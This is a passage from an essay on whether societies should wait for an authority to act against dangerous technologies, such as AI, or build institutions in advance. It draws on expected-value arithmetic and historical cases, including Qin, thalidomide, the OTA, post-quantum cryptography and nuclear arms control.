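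Yudkowsky then imagines a world without that threshold. His example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each either alive or dead. Simple rules determine each cell's next state from its present state and those of its neighbours. In principle the grid can carry out any computation, so Yudkowsky supposes that a large enough one could contain thinking beings. God might interfere with a computer running this program, but not even God could change what mathematically follows from a given starting pattern under the rules. If the rules lead to a tyrant who tortures innocent people and dies happy, then that is what happens. The rules depend only on the states of a cell and its neighbours, and make no exception for extreme suffering.

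Yudkowsky believes that people live in a world governed by physics, which has no rule about fairness. He thinks many atheists still reason as though some outcomes were "not allowed", with democracy, technology or mutually beneficial trade replacing God as the thing that cannot lead to real disaster. He also rejects the idea that nature sets only challenges people can meet. A twelfth-century peasant could do nothing to escape death, however clearly he understood his situation, and Yudkowsky sees no reason why a whole planet should be safer. He adds that people could build some safeguards themselves.

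The essay will not persuade a religious believer, who rejects its starting point. For everyone else, it shows that correction is not guaranteed, but not how likely it is. Governments may still respond to danger in a world without a built-in threshold, just as fire brigades do. Pichai's claim about AI is that frightened people will cooperate, and it does not depend on a law of the universe. A critic therefore has to answer him with evidence of what frightened people and governments actually do.

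*Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?*, from Yudkowsky's later work with Soares, complains that the AI industry and politicians each count on the other. The same complaint applies to talk of an AI race. Nobody can win a race to build something they cannot control, so politicians who want to win one are assuming that engineers will solve the technical problems. An AI policy adviser also told Yudkowsky and Soares in June 2025 that Congress, with some important exceptions, did not seem to believe companies that said they were working on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). As of August 2025, the two saw no serious response from any government. The companies that have since asked for strict limits are still asking someone else to act.

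### The argument in numbers

Put together, these writers support an argument with four premises:

1. Nothing guarantees that an authority will act in time.
2. Most people who hold power have ordinary abilities and motives, and nobody can produce exceptional leaders on demand.
3. If the authority fails or comes late, the harm may be severe and permanent.
4. People can do something now that would reduce the harm even if no authority acted, and its cost is small compared with the harm it would be likely to prevent.

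Therefore, people should prepare instead of only waiting. They can still hope for an authority, and even think that one will probably come. Most of the disagreement is about the fourth premise, which a simple calculation can make more precise.

Let *p* be the chance that the authority acts in time and *L* the loss if it does not. Preparation costs *c* and prevents a share *r* of that loss. Assume for now that the authority, if it does act in time, prevents the whole loss, and that preparing does not change its behaviour. Someone who only waits then has an expected loss of (1 − *p*) × *L*. Someone who prepares reduces this by the share *r* but pays *c* in every case. Preparation pays if

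(1 − *p*) × *r* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that *p* is 0.9, *L* is 1,000, *r* is 0.1 and *c* is 5. The authority is very reliable, and preparation prevents only a tenth of the damage. The left side is still 0.1 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 10, twice the cost. Waiting is better only when *p* is above 0.95. If *p* is 0.41, as in the earlier example of four conditions, preparation is worth 59, almost twelve times its cost.

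A person who feels sure of rescue should allow for being wrong. At a *p* of 0.98, preparation is worth only 2, too little to justify it. But suppose someone is 90% confident in that figure and sees a 10% chance that the authority is much weaker, with a *p* of 0.2. Their average *p* is then 0.902 and preparation is worth 9.8, so a modest doubt about their own judgement is enough to reverse the decision. People who expect a warning shot to prompt the authority to act should allow for the same doubt, since they may be wrong about the warning as well as the response.

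The formula does not always favour preparation. Horowitz's objection to early AI restrictions, that America would fall behind China, amounts to a claim that *c* is large. If *c* were 15 in this example, he would be right. Supporters of early action therefore need to show that their particular measure has a small *c* or is effective, not just that the possible disaster is large.

The assumption that preparing leaves the authority's behaviour unchanged is often false. Research, trained inspectors or a draft law may make a government more likely to act, because it has less work to do when it finally decides to. But preparation may also make people complacent. Politicians may point to a voluntary safety code as a reason not to legislate, and people who have protected themselves may stop pressing for everyone else's protection. If *p* changes by an amount *d*, the condition becomes

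*L* × [(1 − *p*) × *r* + *d* × (1 − *r*)] > *c*.

With the original numbers, a change of two percentage points in either direction makes a large difference:

| Choice | Chance the authority acts in time | Expected harm | Cost of preparing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait only | 0.90 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Prepare, no effect on the authority | 0.90 | 90 | 5 | 95 |
| Prepare, authority more likely to act | 0.92 | 72 | 5 | 77 |
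| Prepare, authority less likely to act | 0.88 | 108 | 5 | 113 |

A fall of little more than half a percentage point in the chance that the authority acts would cancel the benefit of the preparation, because the authority prevents the entire loss when it acts, whereas the preparation prevents only a tenth. When the authority is powerful and fairly reliable, the effect of preparation on its behaviour can matter more than the direct protection. Preparation that an official can later use, such as good evidence or a tested inspection method, is then a much better choice than a private shelter or a promise that gives the official an excuse to do nothing.

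### The fall of Qin

The first objection is that Han Feizi's remedy, relying on law and position, may have failed when it was tried. The king of Qin who admired his writings became the First Emperor in 221 BCE, but the dynasty fell only fourteen years later. Critics have blamed the doctrines of Han Feizi and like-minded thinkers for the rapid collapse. If they are right, waiting for a better ruler may not have been so foolish.

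Burton Watson, in the introduction to his translation *Han Feizi*, mentions the possible reply that Qin's rulers applied the doctrines too severely and ineptly. Han Feizi had urged rulers, for example, to name their heirs promptly, but the First Emperor died in 210 BCE without settling the succession. According to the traditional history, Li Si and a palace eunuch then forged a decree that put a younger son on the throne. This son, the Second Emperor, quoted Han Feizi's account of the hard lives of ancient kings while defending his own right to enjoy himself.

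The reply has some force, but it weakens Han Feizi's promise that his system would work under ordinary rulers, since an ordinary ruler neglects good advice. The historian Pines cites Hsiao Kung-chuan's complaint that the system requires a ruler of unusual talent, able to detect every plot, control all his officials and never reveal his preferences. Hsiao thought that few such rulers had existed in two thousand years. On this reading, Han Feizi's system would still require waiting for a rare ruler, though one with a genius for administration rather than a sage.

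Pines thinks Han Feizi understood the difficulty and tried to solve it by keeping the ruler out of daily government. The sinologist A. C. Graham remarked that an elementary computer could perform such a ruler's functions. But somebody still had to report whether the ministers had done their work, and only other ministers could do that, though Han Feizi had told the ruler never to trust them. His system had no independent source of information and no way to remove a bad ruler.

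According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, later dynasties went on using objective standards to assess their officials, although scholars were ashamed to praise the thinkers who had recommended them. The Han dynasty historian Sima Tan had called those thinkers' approach a one-time policy, unsuitable for constant use, but approved of its clear division of official duties. Qin's collapse is therefore good evidence against harsh rule by an unchecked monarch, but not much evidence for waiting for a better ruler, since none appeared in time to save Qin.

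### A tiger with wings

An authority strong enough to stop a dangerous technology can also use its strength for other purposes. In chapter 40, Han Feizi's critic warns that bad people outnumber good ones, and that giving a bad ruler the power of high position is like giving wings to a tiger, which will fly into the town and eat people. Han Feizi answers that extreme tyrants are as rare as sages. That answer is reasonable for a kingdom that can recover from one terrible reign in a thousand, but it is a poor one if a single tyrant could use surveillance or weapons to make his rule permanent.

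Societies risk tyranny whether they wait for a rescuer or prepare in advance. A rescuer who takes power during an emergency can set his own terms, because frightened people are in a poor position to bargain. Jonas's benign tyrant and Hobbes's sovereign would both present this problem. If people instead create strong powers in advance, a future tyrant may take them over.

Ancient Rome shows both the value and the limits of arranging emergency powers in advance. The republic let a magistrate appoint a dictator to deal with a particular emergency. The dictator had exceptional powers but was supposed to give them up when the task was done, and within six months at most. The arrangement worked for long periods, but the office fell out of use after 202 BCE. Sulla revived it in 82 BCE, after winning a civil war, and took it without a time limit. Julius Caesar became dictator for life in 44 BCE.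 The six-month limit had worked when dictators depended on the republic's other institutions, but those institutions could not enforce it against a general with a stronger army.

The calculation can include this risk as part of the cost of preparation. Suppose the measure in the earlier example creates a new agency with a 1% chance of abuses that do harm equal to 400. The expected harm of 4 raises the total cost from 5 to 9, which is still below the benefit of 10. At a 2% chance, the total rises to 13 and the agency is no longer worth having. Measures that give nobody power over others, such as research or emergency supplies, avoid most of this risk.

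Where coercive power is necessary, the usual answer, following Madison, is that lawmakers should divide it, limit its purpose and let courts and voters take it away. These limits reduce abuse but may also delay action. An inspector who needs three approvals to close a laboratory is less likely to close one out of spite, but also less likely to close a dangerous one in time. The right balance for each technology depends on how quickly the danger grows and how permanent the abuse would be.

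### Acting alone

People who decide not to wait may also do harm. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg analysed this danger in "The Unilateralist's Curse" (2016). In one example, scientists trying to make an HIV vaccine accidentally create a form of the virus that spreads through the air. Publishing the discovery might help people develop defences, but it might also help someone make a weapon. Most of the scientists think publishing it is too risky. One disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and soon the details are widely known.

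Everyone in this example means well. The trouble is that the decision falls to whoever has the most favourable opinion of the action, and that person is especially likely to have overestimated its benefits. Suppose that an action would do more harm than good and that each of ten people has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it worthwhile. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one of them acts is

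1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65.

A single decision-maker would have made the mistake only 10% of the time. The chance of a mistake rises as more people gain the ability to act, even if none of them becomes more careless. This resembles the "winner's curse" at an auction, where the highest bidder is often the person who most overestimated the prize's value.

The paper recommends a principle of conformity, under which people in this situation should be less ready to act on their own judgement. They can discuss the evidence with the others before deciding. If that is impossible, each can reflect that acting alone only matters when everyone else has held back, and that the others' restraint is evidence against the action. Or they can defer to what the group would decide. If the ten people acted only when at least six approved, the chance of the mistake would fall from 65% to about 1 in 7,000. Real people share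 information and prejudices, so the improvement would be smaller but could still be large.

This is a strong objection to drastic action by individuals, such as releasing particles into the atmosphere to cool the planet or sabotaging a laboratory. It may also apply to a company that builds a dangerous technology because it trusts itself to be more careful than its rivals. The objection is much weaker against measures that are easy to reverse and put few other people at risk. Studying a danger, storing medical supplies and drafting a law for others to debate are all ways to act now without forcing a decision on anyone.

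The principle of conformity also has a problem. If ten people all hold back because the other nine are holding back, their restraint shows very little about whether the action is wise, and the group is back to waiting. If any one of the ten can veto a useful action, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly opposing it, the chance that somebody blocks it is again about 65%. A group can partly avoid both problems if its members record their opinions before hearing the others', and if they agree in advance on a deadline and on how many votes it takes to act.

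## The case for building institutions before the danger arrives

Hobbes and Bostrom argue that some dangers need an authority with real power, and Han Feizi argues that nobody can count on a wise person to hold it. People who accept both points want to create the authority while things are still calm and design it so that ordinary officials can run it. The main designs differ in how much people must know in advance and how much power officials get.

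### Keeping choices reversible

Collingridge expected people to know very little in advance, so he advised them to choose technologies they could correct later. In his later work on large engineering projects, he wrote that big units, long construction times, heavy investment and dependence on special infrastructure make correction difficult. An electricity company that orders one giant power station may learn ten years later that it didn't need it, whereas a company that adds small stations year by year can stop when it has enough.

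Flexibility usually costs something. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a rigid design costs 100 and replacing it would cost another 200, while a flexible design costs 110 and replacing it would cost 20. If *q* is the chance that the design proves harmful and needs replacing, the flexible one is cheaper on average when

110 + 20*q* < 100 + 200*q*,

which means when *q* is above about 0.056. Buyers do not need to know what the harm will be, only that the chance of a serious one is greater than about one in eighteen. They do still need a rough idea of the replacement costs, which was part of Croy's complaint.

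Someone also has to enforce Collingridge's advice, because sellers often profit when customers cannot easily leave, and a buyer who pays extra for flexibility may lose business to a competitor who doesn't.

### Learning before the harm

David Guston, a political scientist at Arizona State University, developed a broader approach called anticipatory governance. He defines it as a capacity, spread through society, to manage emerging technologies "while such management is still possible". It has three parts. Foresight means considering several plausible futures instead of relying on one forecast. Engagement means asking ordinary people what they want from a technology before companies settle its design. Integration means bringing social scientists and ethicists into laboratories while researchers are still making choices.

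Guston's centre tried all three on nanotechnology. In 2008 it helped run a forum in which about 75 citizens at six sites across the United States discussed technologies for enhancing human abilities. His colleague Erik Fisher spent time in an engineering laboratory, regularly asking researchers why they had chosen one method over another, and reported that some of them changed their methods as a result. Guston compares this work to physical training, which makes people stronger even if they don't know what they will have to lift. The weakness is that nobody in the programme could stop a dangerous project, and a laboratory that ignored Fisher's questions faced no consequences.

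Technology assessment is an older and more official form of foresight, in which specialists study a technology's likely effects for lawmakers. The United States Congress created its Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972. Before then, members had voted on supersonic aircraft and missile defence with little technical advice except from the executive branch and companies with a stake in the outcome.

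A congressional committee would ask the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) for a study, and a board of six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, would decide whether to approve it. The staff then recruited an advisory panel of experts and affected groups, commissioned research and sent drafts to outside reviewers. They presented several policy options in the final report but recommended none. The OTA produced about 750 studies. In 1983, for example, its staff found little evidence that lie detectors could reliably screen employees, and in 1988 Congress barred most private employers from using them that way.

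Republicans won both houses of Congress in 1994 after promising to shrink the government, and they wanted to start with Congress's own budget. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) cost about $22 million a year. Critics complained that many of its studies arrived too late to help with a vote and that members could get advice elsewhere. Some Republicans had also distrusted it since the 1980s, when it published work that cast doubt on President Reagan's plan for missile defence. Congress ended its funding, and the office closed in September 1995. The political scientist Bruce Bimber has argued that the OTA survived as long as it did by staying strictly neutral between the parties. Its neutrality made its work credible, but probably also explains why so few members fought to save it.

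### Approval before sale: thalidomide

Requiring approval before sale gives officials a power that the OTA never had. They can keep a product off the market until the company shows that it is safe, and the company has to pay for the evidence.

The United States began requiring safety tests for new medicines only after a disaster. In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company wanted to sell a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug. Its chief chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison, and the company sold the mixture as Elixir Sulfanilamide without testing its safety. More than 100 people died, many of them children. Selling an untested medicine was legal, so the Food and Drug Administration could seize the product only because the word "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, which it did not. Reformers had been trying to pass a stronger law since 1933, and Congress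 passed one in June 1938.

In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company applied under that law to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in West Germany. The FDA gave the application to Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had joined the agency a month earlier. As a student, she had helped investigate the Elixir Sulfanilamide deaths. If she did not respond within sixty days, Merrell could start selling the drug.

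Kelsey and two colleagues, a chemist and a pharmacologist, thought the safety evidence was poor, so she told the company its application was incomplete. Each time Merrell sent more material, another sixty-day period began. The company's representatives contacted the agency about fifty times and complained to her superiors. In February 1961 she read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* from a doctor whose patients had developed nerve damage after taking the drug for a long time. She asked Merrell about this, and then asked for evidence that the drug was safe during pregnancy, which the company could not supply. That November the German paediatrician Widukind Lenz linked thalidomide to severe limb defects in babies, and its German maker withdrew the drug. Merrell gave up its application in March 1962.

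By the usual estimate, thalidomide harmed more than 10,000 children in 46 countries, and many of them died in infancy. The FDA counted 17 in the United States. Some of their mothers had gotten the drug abroad, and others had gotten it from American doctors, because the 1938 law put few limits on experimental use and Merrell had sent more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,000 doctors. The journalist Jennifer Vanderbes argues in *Wonder Drug* (2023) that the official American count is too low, but even a count several times higher would be small for a country of that size.

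Canada also required companies to submit safety evidence, but its officials accepted what they received. Thalidomide went on sale there in April 1961 and stayed on sale until March 1962, months after it was withdrawn in Germany. It harmed more than 100 Canadian children. The United States had about ten times as many people, so the same decision there might have harmed more than 1,000.

The comparison shows how much harm the FDA prevented, but it is awkward for anyone who wants institutions that don't depend on virtue, because the two countries had similar laws and the result depended on who read the application. The American law even favoured approval, since an official who did nothing would have let the drug through after sixty days. Congress corrected this in October 1962. Companies then had to wait for the FDA's approval, so inaction kept a drug off the market. They also had to show that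 a drug worked, and researchers generally had to obtain patients' consent to experiments.

The new default also had a drawback. When an official approves a dangerous drug, everyone can see the victims, but few people notice the patients who die waiting for a good one. The economist Sam Peltzman found in 1973 that the number of new drugs reaching the American market had fallen by more than half after the change, and argued that patients had lost more than they had gained. Other researchers have disputed how much of the fall the law caused.

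Congress built the institution before thalidomide, but it did so in response to an earlier disaster, so Kelsey's case is also limited as evidence of foresight. It is better evidence that an agency with a general duty to check safety can stop a danger its founders never imagined.

### Many centres of authority

The FDA could protect Americans but not Canadians, and no other American agency would have checked the application if Kelsey had made a mistake. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, studied systems that rely less on a single body. In these systems, which she called polycentric, many authorities of different sizes make and enforce rules, often for overlapping groups of people.

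In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom described communities that had shared pastures, forests or water for centuries without ruining them. They had escaped the trap that caught the ten imaginary companies without needing Hobbes's sovereign. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 forbade anyone to send more cows to the shared mountain pasture than he could feed through the winter. Neighbours could easily count one another's cows, and the official who fined an offender kept half the money, so he did not need to be public-spirited to enforce the rule. Ostrom found that lasting arrangements tended to have rules that the users helped to make, monitors who answered to the users, and penalties that started small and rose for repeat offenders.

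She later applied the idea to climate change. In a 2009 paper for the World Bank, she argued that cities, regions and companies should not wait for a global treaty, because they could cut emissions themselves and learn from one another's attempts.

Whether many authorities are better than one depends on how the danger spreads. Suppose that three agencies each have a 0.8 chance, independently, of acting in time. If any one of them can stop the danger alone, they succeed with probability 1 − 0.2³, or 0.992. But if a developer can move to whichever country has the weakest rules, all three must act, and the probability falls to 0.8³, or 0.512. The villagers of Törbel did not face this problem, because they could not move their pasture to another country. They could also survive a few cheats, whereas a society may not survive even one if the technology can cause a catastrophe from a single site.

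### Replacing the internet's locks

Cryptography is a recent case where officials prepared a remedy years before they needed it. Public-key cryptography lets two computers agree on a secret key over an open network, and lets a browser check that a website is genuine. Its security depends on very hard mathematical problems, such as factoring the product of two large prime numbers. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could solve the problems behind the most widely used systems, though nobody has yet built such a computer.

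In 2016 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited cryptographers around the world to propose replacements for encryption that future quantum computers could break, and to attack one another's proposals. It received 82 submissions. By 2022 researchers had broken one of the finalists, Rainbow, with a laptop over a weekend, and another candidate, SIKE, with an ordinary computer in about an hour. The contest worked much as Madison wanted government to work, because rival experts had a personal motive to find each other's mistakes. NIST finalised its main standards on 13 August 2024, and they were ready for immediate use, according to the National Quantum Initiative's *NIST Releases Post-Quantum Encryption Standards* (2024).

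AI has since become part of this testing. In July 2026, Anthropic announced that its researchers had used a Claude model to find an attack that weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature system. The model took about 60 hours, and NIST was still evaluating HAWK at the time, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*. The flaw was therefore found before anyone had to rely on the system.

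Quantum computers then proved not to be the only threat to cryptography. On 2 December 2026 US cybersecurity officials announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography already in use (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's new standards, which use different mathematics. Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), called the discovery new and valid (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, The Record).

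If NIST had started its contest only after this warning and worked at the same pace, the replacements would have been ready in about 2034. Preparing for one danger had left it partly ready for another, as Guston's comparison with physical training would suggest. The timing was also lucky. In July, the cryptographer Matthew Green had argued that there could be no better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the world was already changing its algorithms (quoted in Willison, 2026).

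Outsiders cannot yet judge how serious the weaknesses are. Neither the governments nor the companies have named the affected algorithms, and the companies have also withheld their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries. Whitehouse would not tell journalists whether an attack would require a quantum computer. Soghoian (2026) complains in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that the experts who could explain the matter are staying quiet. Secrecy may well be sensible while people replace the old systems, but it requires the public to trust the companies and agencies that know the details.

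The new standards may also need replacing. The security expert Bruce Schneier was surprised by the official advice to move to them quickly, because the new algorithms are all relatively recent (Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*). Anthropic, which had just published separate research on the mathematics behind two of the standards, found no practical way to break them but was "somewhat less confident" in that mathematics over the long run (Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). In line with Collingridge's advice, security specialists therefore recommend "crypto-agility", which means knowing where an organisation uses cryptography and being able to replace it without disrupting everything else.

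Having a standard is also very different from using it. The table shows the share of internet connections or computers that use or support post-quantum protection. The first figure comes from the internet company Cloudflare and appears in GeekRadar's *Cloudflare is speeding up its post-quantum upgrade. Website identity is next* (2026). The figures for web, mail and remote desktop servers come from tests of up to 10,000 addresses for each service, reported in *Empirical Assessment of Post-Quantum Cryptography Adoption Status in TLS* (Haque, Vinberg and colleagues, 2026). The figure for SSH, a system for logging in to distant computers, comes from the same team's survey of 1.52 million machines, *Empirical Study of Post-Quantum Cryptography Adoption Status in SSH Infrastructure* (2026).

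| Connections or computers | Share with post-quantum protection | Source |
|---|---|---|
| People's connections to Cloudflare | 73% | GeekRadar |
| UK internet traffic | about 70% | Martin |
| SSH computers | 45.2% | Haque and colleagues |
| Web servers | 9.1% | Haque and colleagues |
| Mail servers | 0.45–0.64% | Haque and colleagues |
| Remote desktop servers | 0.01% | Haque and colleagues |

The high figures at the top come largely from a few big companies, which can upgrade millions of connections at once. But Cloudflare's 73% refers only to how connections agree on secret keys, and those connections still use older cryptography to prove a website's identity. The separate connection between Cloudflare and a site's own server may also be unprotected.

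Cloudflare (2026) has moved its deadline for a complete switch from 2029 to 2027, and Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish in the first half of that year. Government deadlines are later. An executive order of June 2026 gives US federal agencies until the end of 2030 to change how their most important systems agree on keys, and until the end of 2031 for digital signatures, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Britain still wants its highest-priority systems to switch by the end of 2030. NIST needed less than eight years to prepare the remedy, and governments may take almost as long to install it. No upgrade can protect messages that spies have already copied and stored, hoping to read them later.

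### Rules for the wrong danger

Critics of early action argue that legislators may regulate the wrong thing. The Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance* makes this complaint about the European Union's AI Act, which will be hard to amend and may commit officials to a path that AI does not follow. The centre wants governments to hire more technical experts and speed up their procedures rather than wait.

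Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, proposes "if-then" rules. Officials would agree in advance which abilities or patterns of accidents would automatically trigger stricter controls or a suspension, and would review the rules every three or six months. Nobody has tested this framework, and a trigger is useful only if someone is measuring the right thing.

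Legislators can avoid much of the problem by giving an agency a general task instead of a detailed list of dangers. The 1938 law did not mention birth defects, but it let Kelsey ask about anything that affected safety. But a general task also leaves more to officials' judgement, so it matters more who influences them.

### Agencies that serve their industry

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Companies care far more about a regulator's decisions than most citizens, who barely notice them. Regulators also depend on companies for information and sometimes for their next jobs. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, let Boeing employees do much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people.

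An agency can also serve the interests of another part of government. In 2006 NIST approved a method of generating random numbers that the National Security Agency had promoted. The next year, two independent cryptographers showed that the method's designer could have built in a secret way to predict the numbers. Documents leaked in 2013 strengthened the suspicion that this had happened, and NIST withdrew its approval in 2014.

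This episode supports Ostrom's case for several centres of authority, because people outside NIST found the problem. It also shows the limits of outside criticism, since the method kept its approval for seven years after their warning. NIST ran much of its later contest in public, so outsiders could attack a proposal before it became a standard. Other common safeguards are to separate the officials who promote an industry from those who police it, and to publish the evidence behind each decision. These safeguards make capture harder but cannot rule it out. Still, an agency that an industry partly controls may be better than none, provided it doesn't give the public false confidence that someone is protecting them.

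### Paying for the quiet years

An institution that prevents disasters has little visible evidence of its success. In a 2009 study, the political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared US disaster spending with election results. Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on relief after a disaster but not for spending on preparation beforehand, although Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar of preparation saved about $15 in later damage. Politicians who want to be re-elected therefore have a reason to delay spending until after a disaster.

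Regular work helps an institution survive. The FDA reviews medicines every year, even when none is as dangerous as thalidomide, and the international nuclear and ozone bodies that existed before their crises also had routine work. A dedicated source of income helps too. Since 1992 drug companies have paid the FDA fees for reviewing their products, and these now cover about two thirds of the cost of its human drugs programme. But the fees also make the agency depend on the companies it regulates, which can worsen regulatory capture.

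The OTA had no regular duties that Congress was required to rely on, and no income of its own. Congress never repealed the 1972 law that created it, so legislators could reopen it just by funding it. In 2019 the House of Representatives approved $6 million to do so, but the money was dropped in negotiations with the Senate.

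## What moral appeals have achieved without enforcement

A respected person can condemn a dangerous technology in an afternoon, while founding an agency takes years, and a legislature can close it when it no longer wants to fund it. Han Feizi thought that persuasion could not govern even three families, but he offered no evidence. If he was wrong and condemnation alone changes what people do, waiting for a moral authority is a much better plan than it has looked so far.

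The effect of moral appeals is hard to test because people readily praise an appeal that asks for what they already wanted. The most useful evidence therefore comes from people who stood to gain from a technology, heard someone they respected condemn it, and had to decide whether to give it up.

### The council that banned the crossbow

In April 1139 Pope Innocent II presided over the Second Lateran Council in Rome, which at least five hundred churchmen attended, according to EWTN's *History and Text*. The council's canon 29 banned the use of the "murderous art of crossbowmen and archers, which is hateful to God" against Christians and Catholics, under penalty of anathema, a solemn form of excommunication. An excommunicated lord in the twelfth century could lose the obedience of his subjects, so Innocent had more leverage than a modern preacher. But he depended on local bishops to apply the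 penalty, often to the lords who protected those bishops.

Popular histories often call the canon a ban on the crossbow. Its wording also covers ordinary bows, and it protects only Christians, so crusaders could still shoot at Muslims. Una Voce Canada's *Second General Council of the Lateran* (2017) identifies the condemned weapon as the stone-throwing catapult, perhaps because the Latin word for crossbowmen comes from *ballista*, a Roman siege engine. Other commentators have suggested that the canon dealt with shooting contests. A Polish article on the Church's medieval thinking about war, *Zakaz używania łuku i kuszy w średniowiecznej myśli Kościoła katolickiego o wojnie*, reads the canon literally, as a ban on bows and crossbows in fighting between Christians, and concludes that it seems to have had little effect.

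Rulers kept using crossbowmen and archers despite the Church's ban. Richard I of England used crossbowmen enthusiastically and died of a crossbow wound in 1199. His brother John hired so many foreign crossbowmen that Magna Carta made him promise to send them home, though the barons objected to mercenaries rather than to the weapon. Genoese crossbowmen fought for the French king at Crécy in 1346, and in 1363 Edward III ordered Englishmen to practise archery on holidays. The Church repeated the ban in its law collection of 1234, but its lawyers held that it did not apply in a just war. Most rulers considered their own wars just, so the ban restricted very little.

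One French court poet claimed that the French had not known the crossbow until Richard brought it to them, and some later writers took this as a sign that the canon had worked for a while. Even if they were right, the restraint ended as soon as one king found it inconvenient. A crossbow let a soldier with little training kill an armoured knight, and a lord who gave it up while his neighbours kept it might lose his castle. Unlike Innocent, the Tokugawa shoguns could pay gunsmiths to make something else and had no armed rival nearby.

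### The scientists who built the bomb

The physicists and chemists of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb, knew far more about their weapon than the bishops knew about crossbows. In June 1945 seven of them at the project's Chicago laboratory, led by the Nobel prize-winner James Franck, sent the government a report on how to use it. They argued that the United States could not keep its lead for more than a few years, and that if it dropped the bomb on Japan without warning, other countries would not trust it when it later proposed a ban on atomic weapons. They suggested first exploding a bomb in a desert or on a barren island in front of representatives of the United Nations.

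Officials put the idea of a demonstration to four other scientists, including Robert Oppenheimer, and the panel replied that it could think of none likely to end the war. On 17 July, the day after the first test explosion, Leo Szilard and 69 colleagues signed a more openly moral petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, held the petition until 1 August. Truman was abroad and almost certainly never saw it. The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August.

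Szilard and his colleagues lost most of their leverage once the government had a working bomb. They could have threatened to stop work in 1943, but most of them feared a German bomb then and wanted to continue. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, left the project in late 1944 after learning that Germany was not close to building a bomb, and the work continued without him.

The scientists also disagreed with one another. In July 1945 the Chicago laboratory polled 150 of them. Of these, 15% wanted to use the bomb in whatever way was militarily most effective, 46% wanted a "military demonstration" in Japan followed by a new chance to surrender, and 26% wanted a demonstration in the United States with Japanese observers. Only 13% wanted to keep the bomb out of the war altogether. The most popular answer was vague enough that some people later read it as support for the bombing of Hiroshima. Officials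 who wanted to ignore Franck could easily find equally distinguished scientists who disagreed with him.

The scientists did better after the war, when a bill in Congress would have given military officers a large role in running atomic research. They lobbied against it in Washington, and in 1946 Congress put a civilian commission in charge instead. This time they were appealing to people who had the power to decide, had an alternative bill to vote for, and didn't need any foreign government to agree.

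### Why the Baruch Plan failed

International control needed other governments, and some of the same scientists tried to design a system that would not rely on goodwill. In March 1946 the State Department published the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, much of which Oppenheimer had written. It argued that inspectors could not police a promise not to build bombs, because a country could use the same uranium mines and plants for electricity or for weapons. It proposed that an international authority own the mines and run all the dangerous plants, leaving countries to do only the safer work. Inspectors would not have to guess a country's intentions, because having its own uranium mine would already break the rules. The authority would also spread its plants around the world, so that if one country seized those on its territory, the others would still have plants on theirs and perhaps a year to respond.

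Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations in June 1946. Baruch added swift punishment for violators and insisted that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape it. The United States would give up its bombs only once the system was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, with countries first banning the bomb and destroying every existing one within three months. He refused to give up the veto. Each side asked the other to take the first risk, which Hobbes thought nobody could safely do without a common power over them. At the end of the year ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could still veto it in the Security Council.

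Some historians blame Baruch's demands about the veto for the plan's failure. Others doubt that Stalin would have accepted any version of it, since he had made a Soviet bomb an urgent priority in August 1945 and would have had to let foreigners own mines and factories inside his country. The second view seems more likely. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. Franck's committee had been right about how short the American lead would be, but this had not helped its appeal.

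### The manifesto and the test ban

In July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell published a manifesto that Albert Einstein had signed a few days before his death. Nine other scientists also signed. The signatories, whose only leverage over governments was their fame, warned that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race. They asked governments to admit publicly that a world war could not serve their purposes and to settle all their disputes peacefully.

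Eight years later the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water. People who give the manifesto some credit for this agreement point to the Pugwash conferences, which grew out of it. From 1957 the conferences brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War, many of whom advised their governments. At a meeting in 1962, American and Soviet participants proposed sealed automatic stations that could detect underground tests without resident inspectors. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev took up the idea in a letter to President Kennedy that December.

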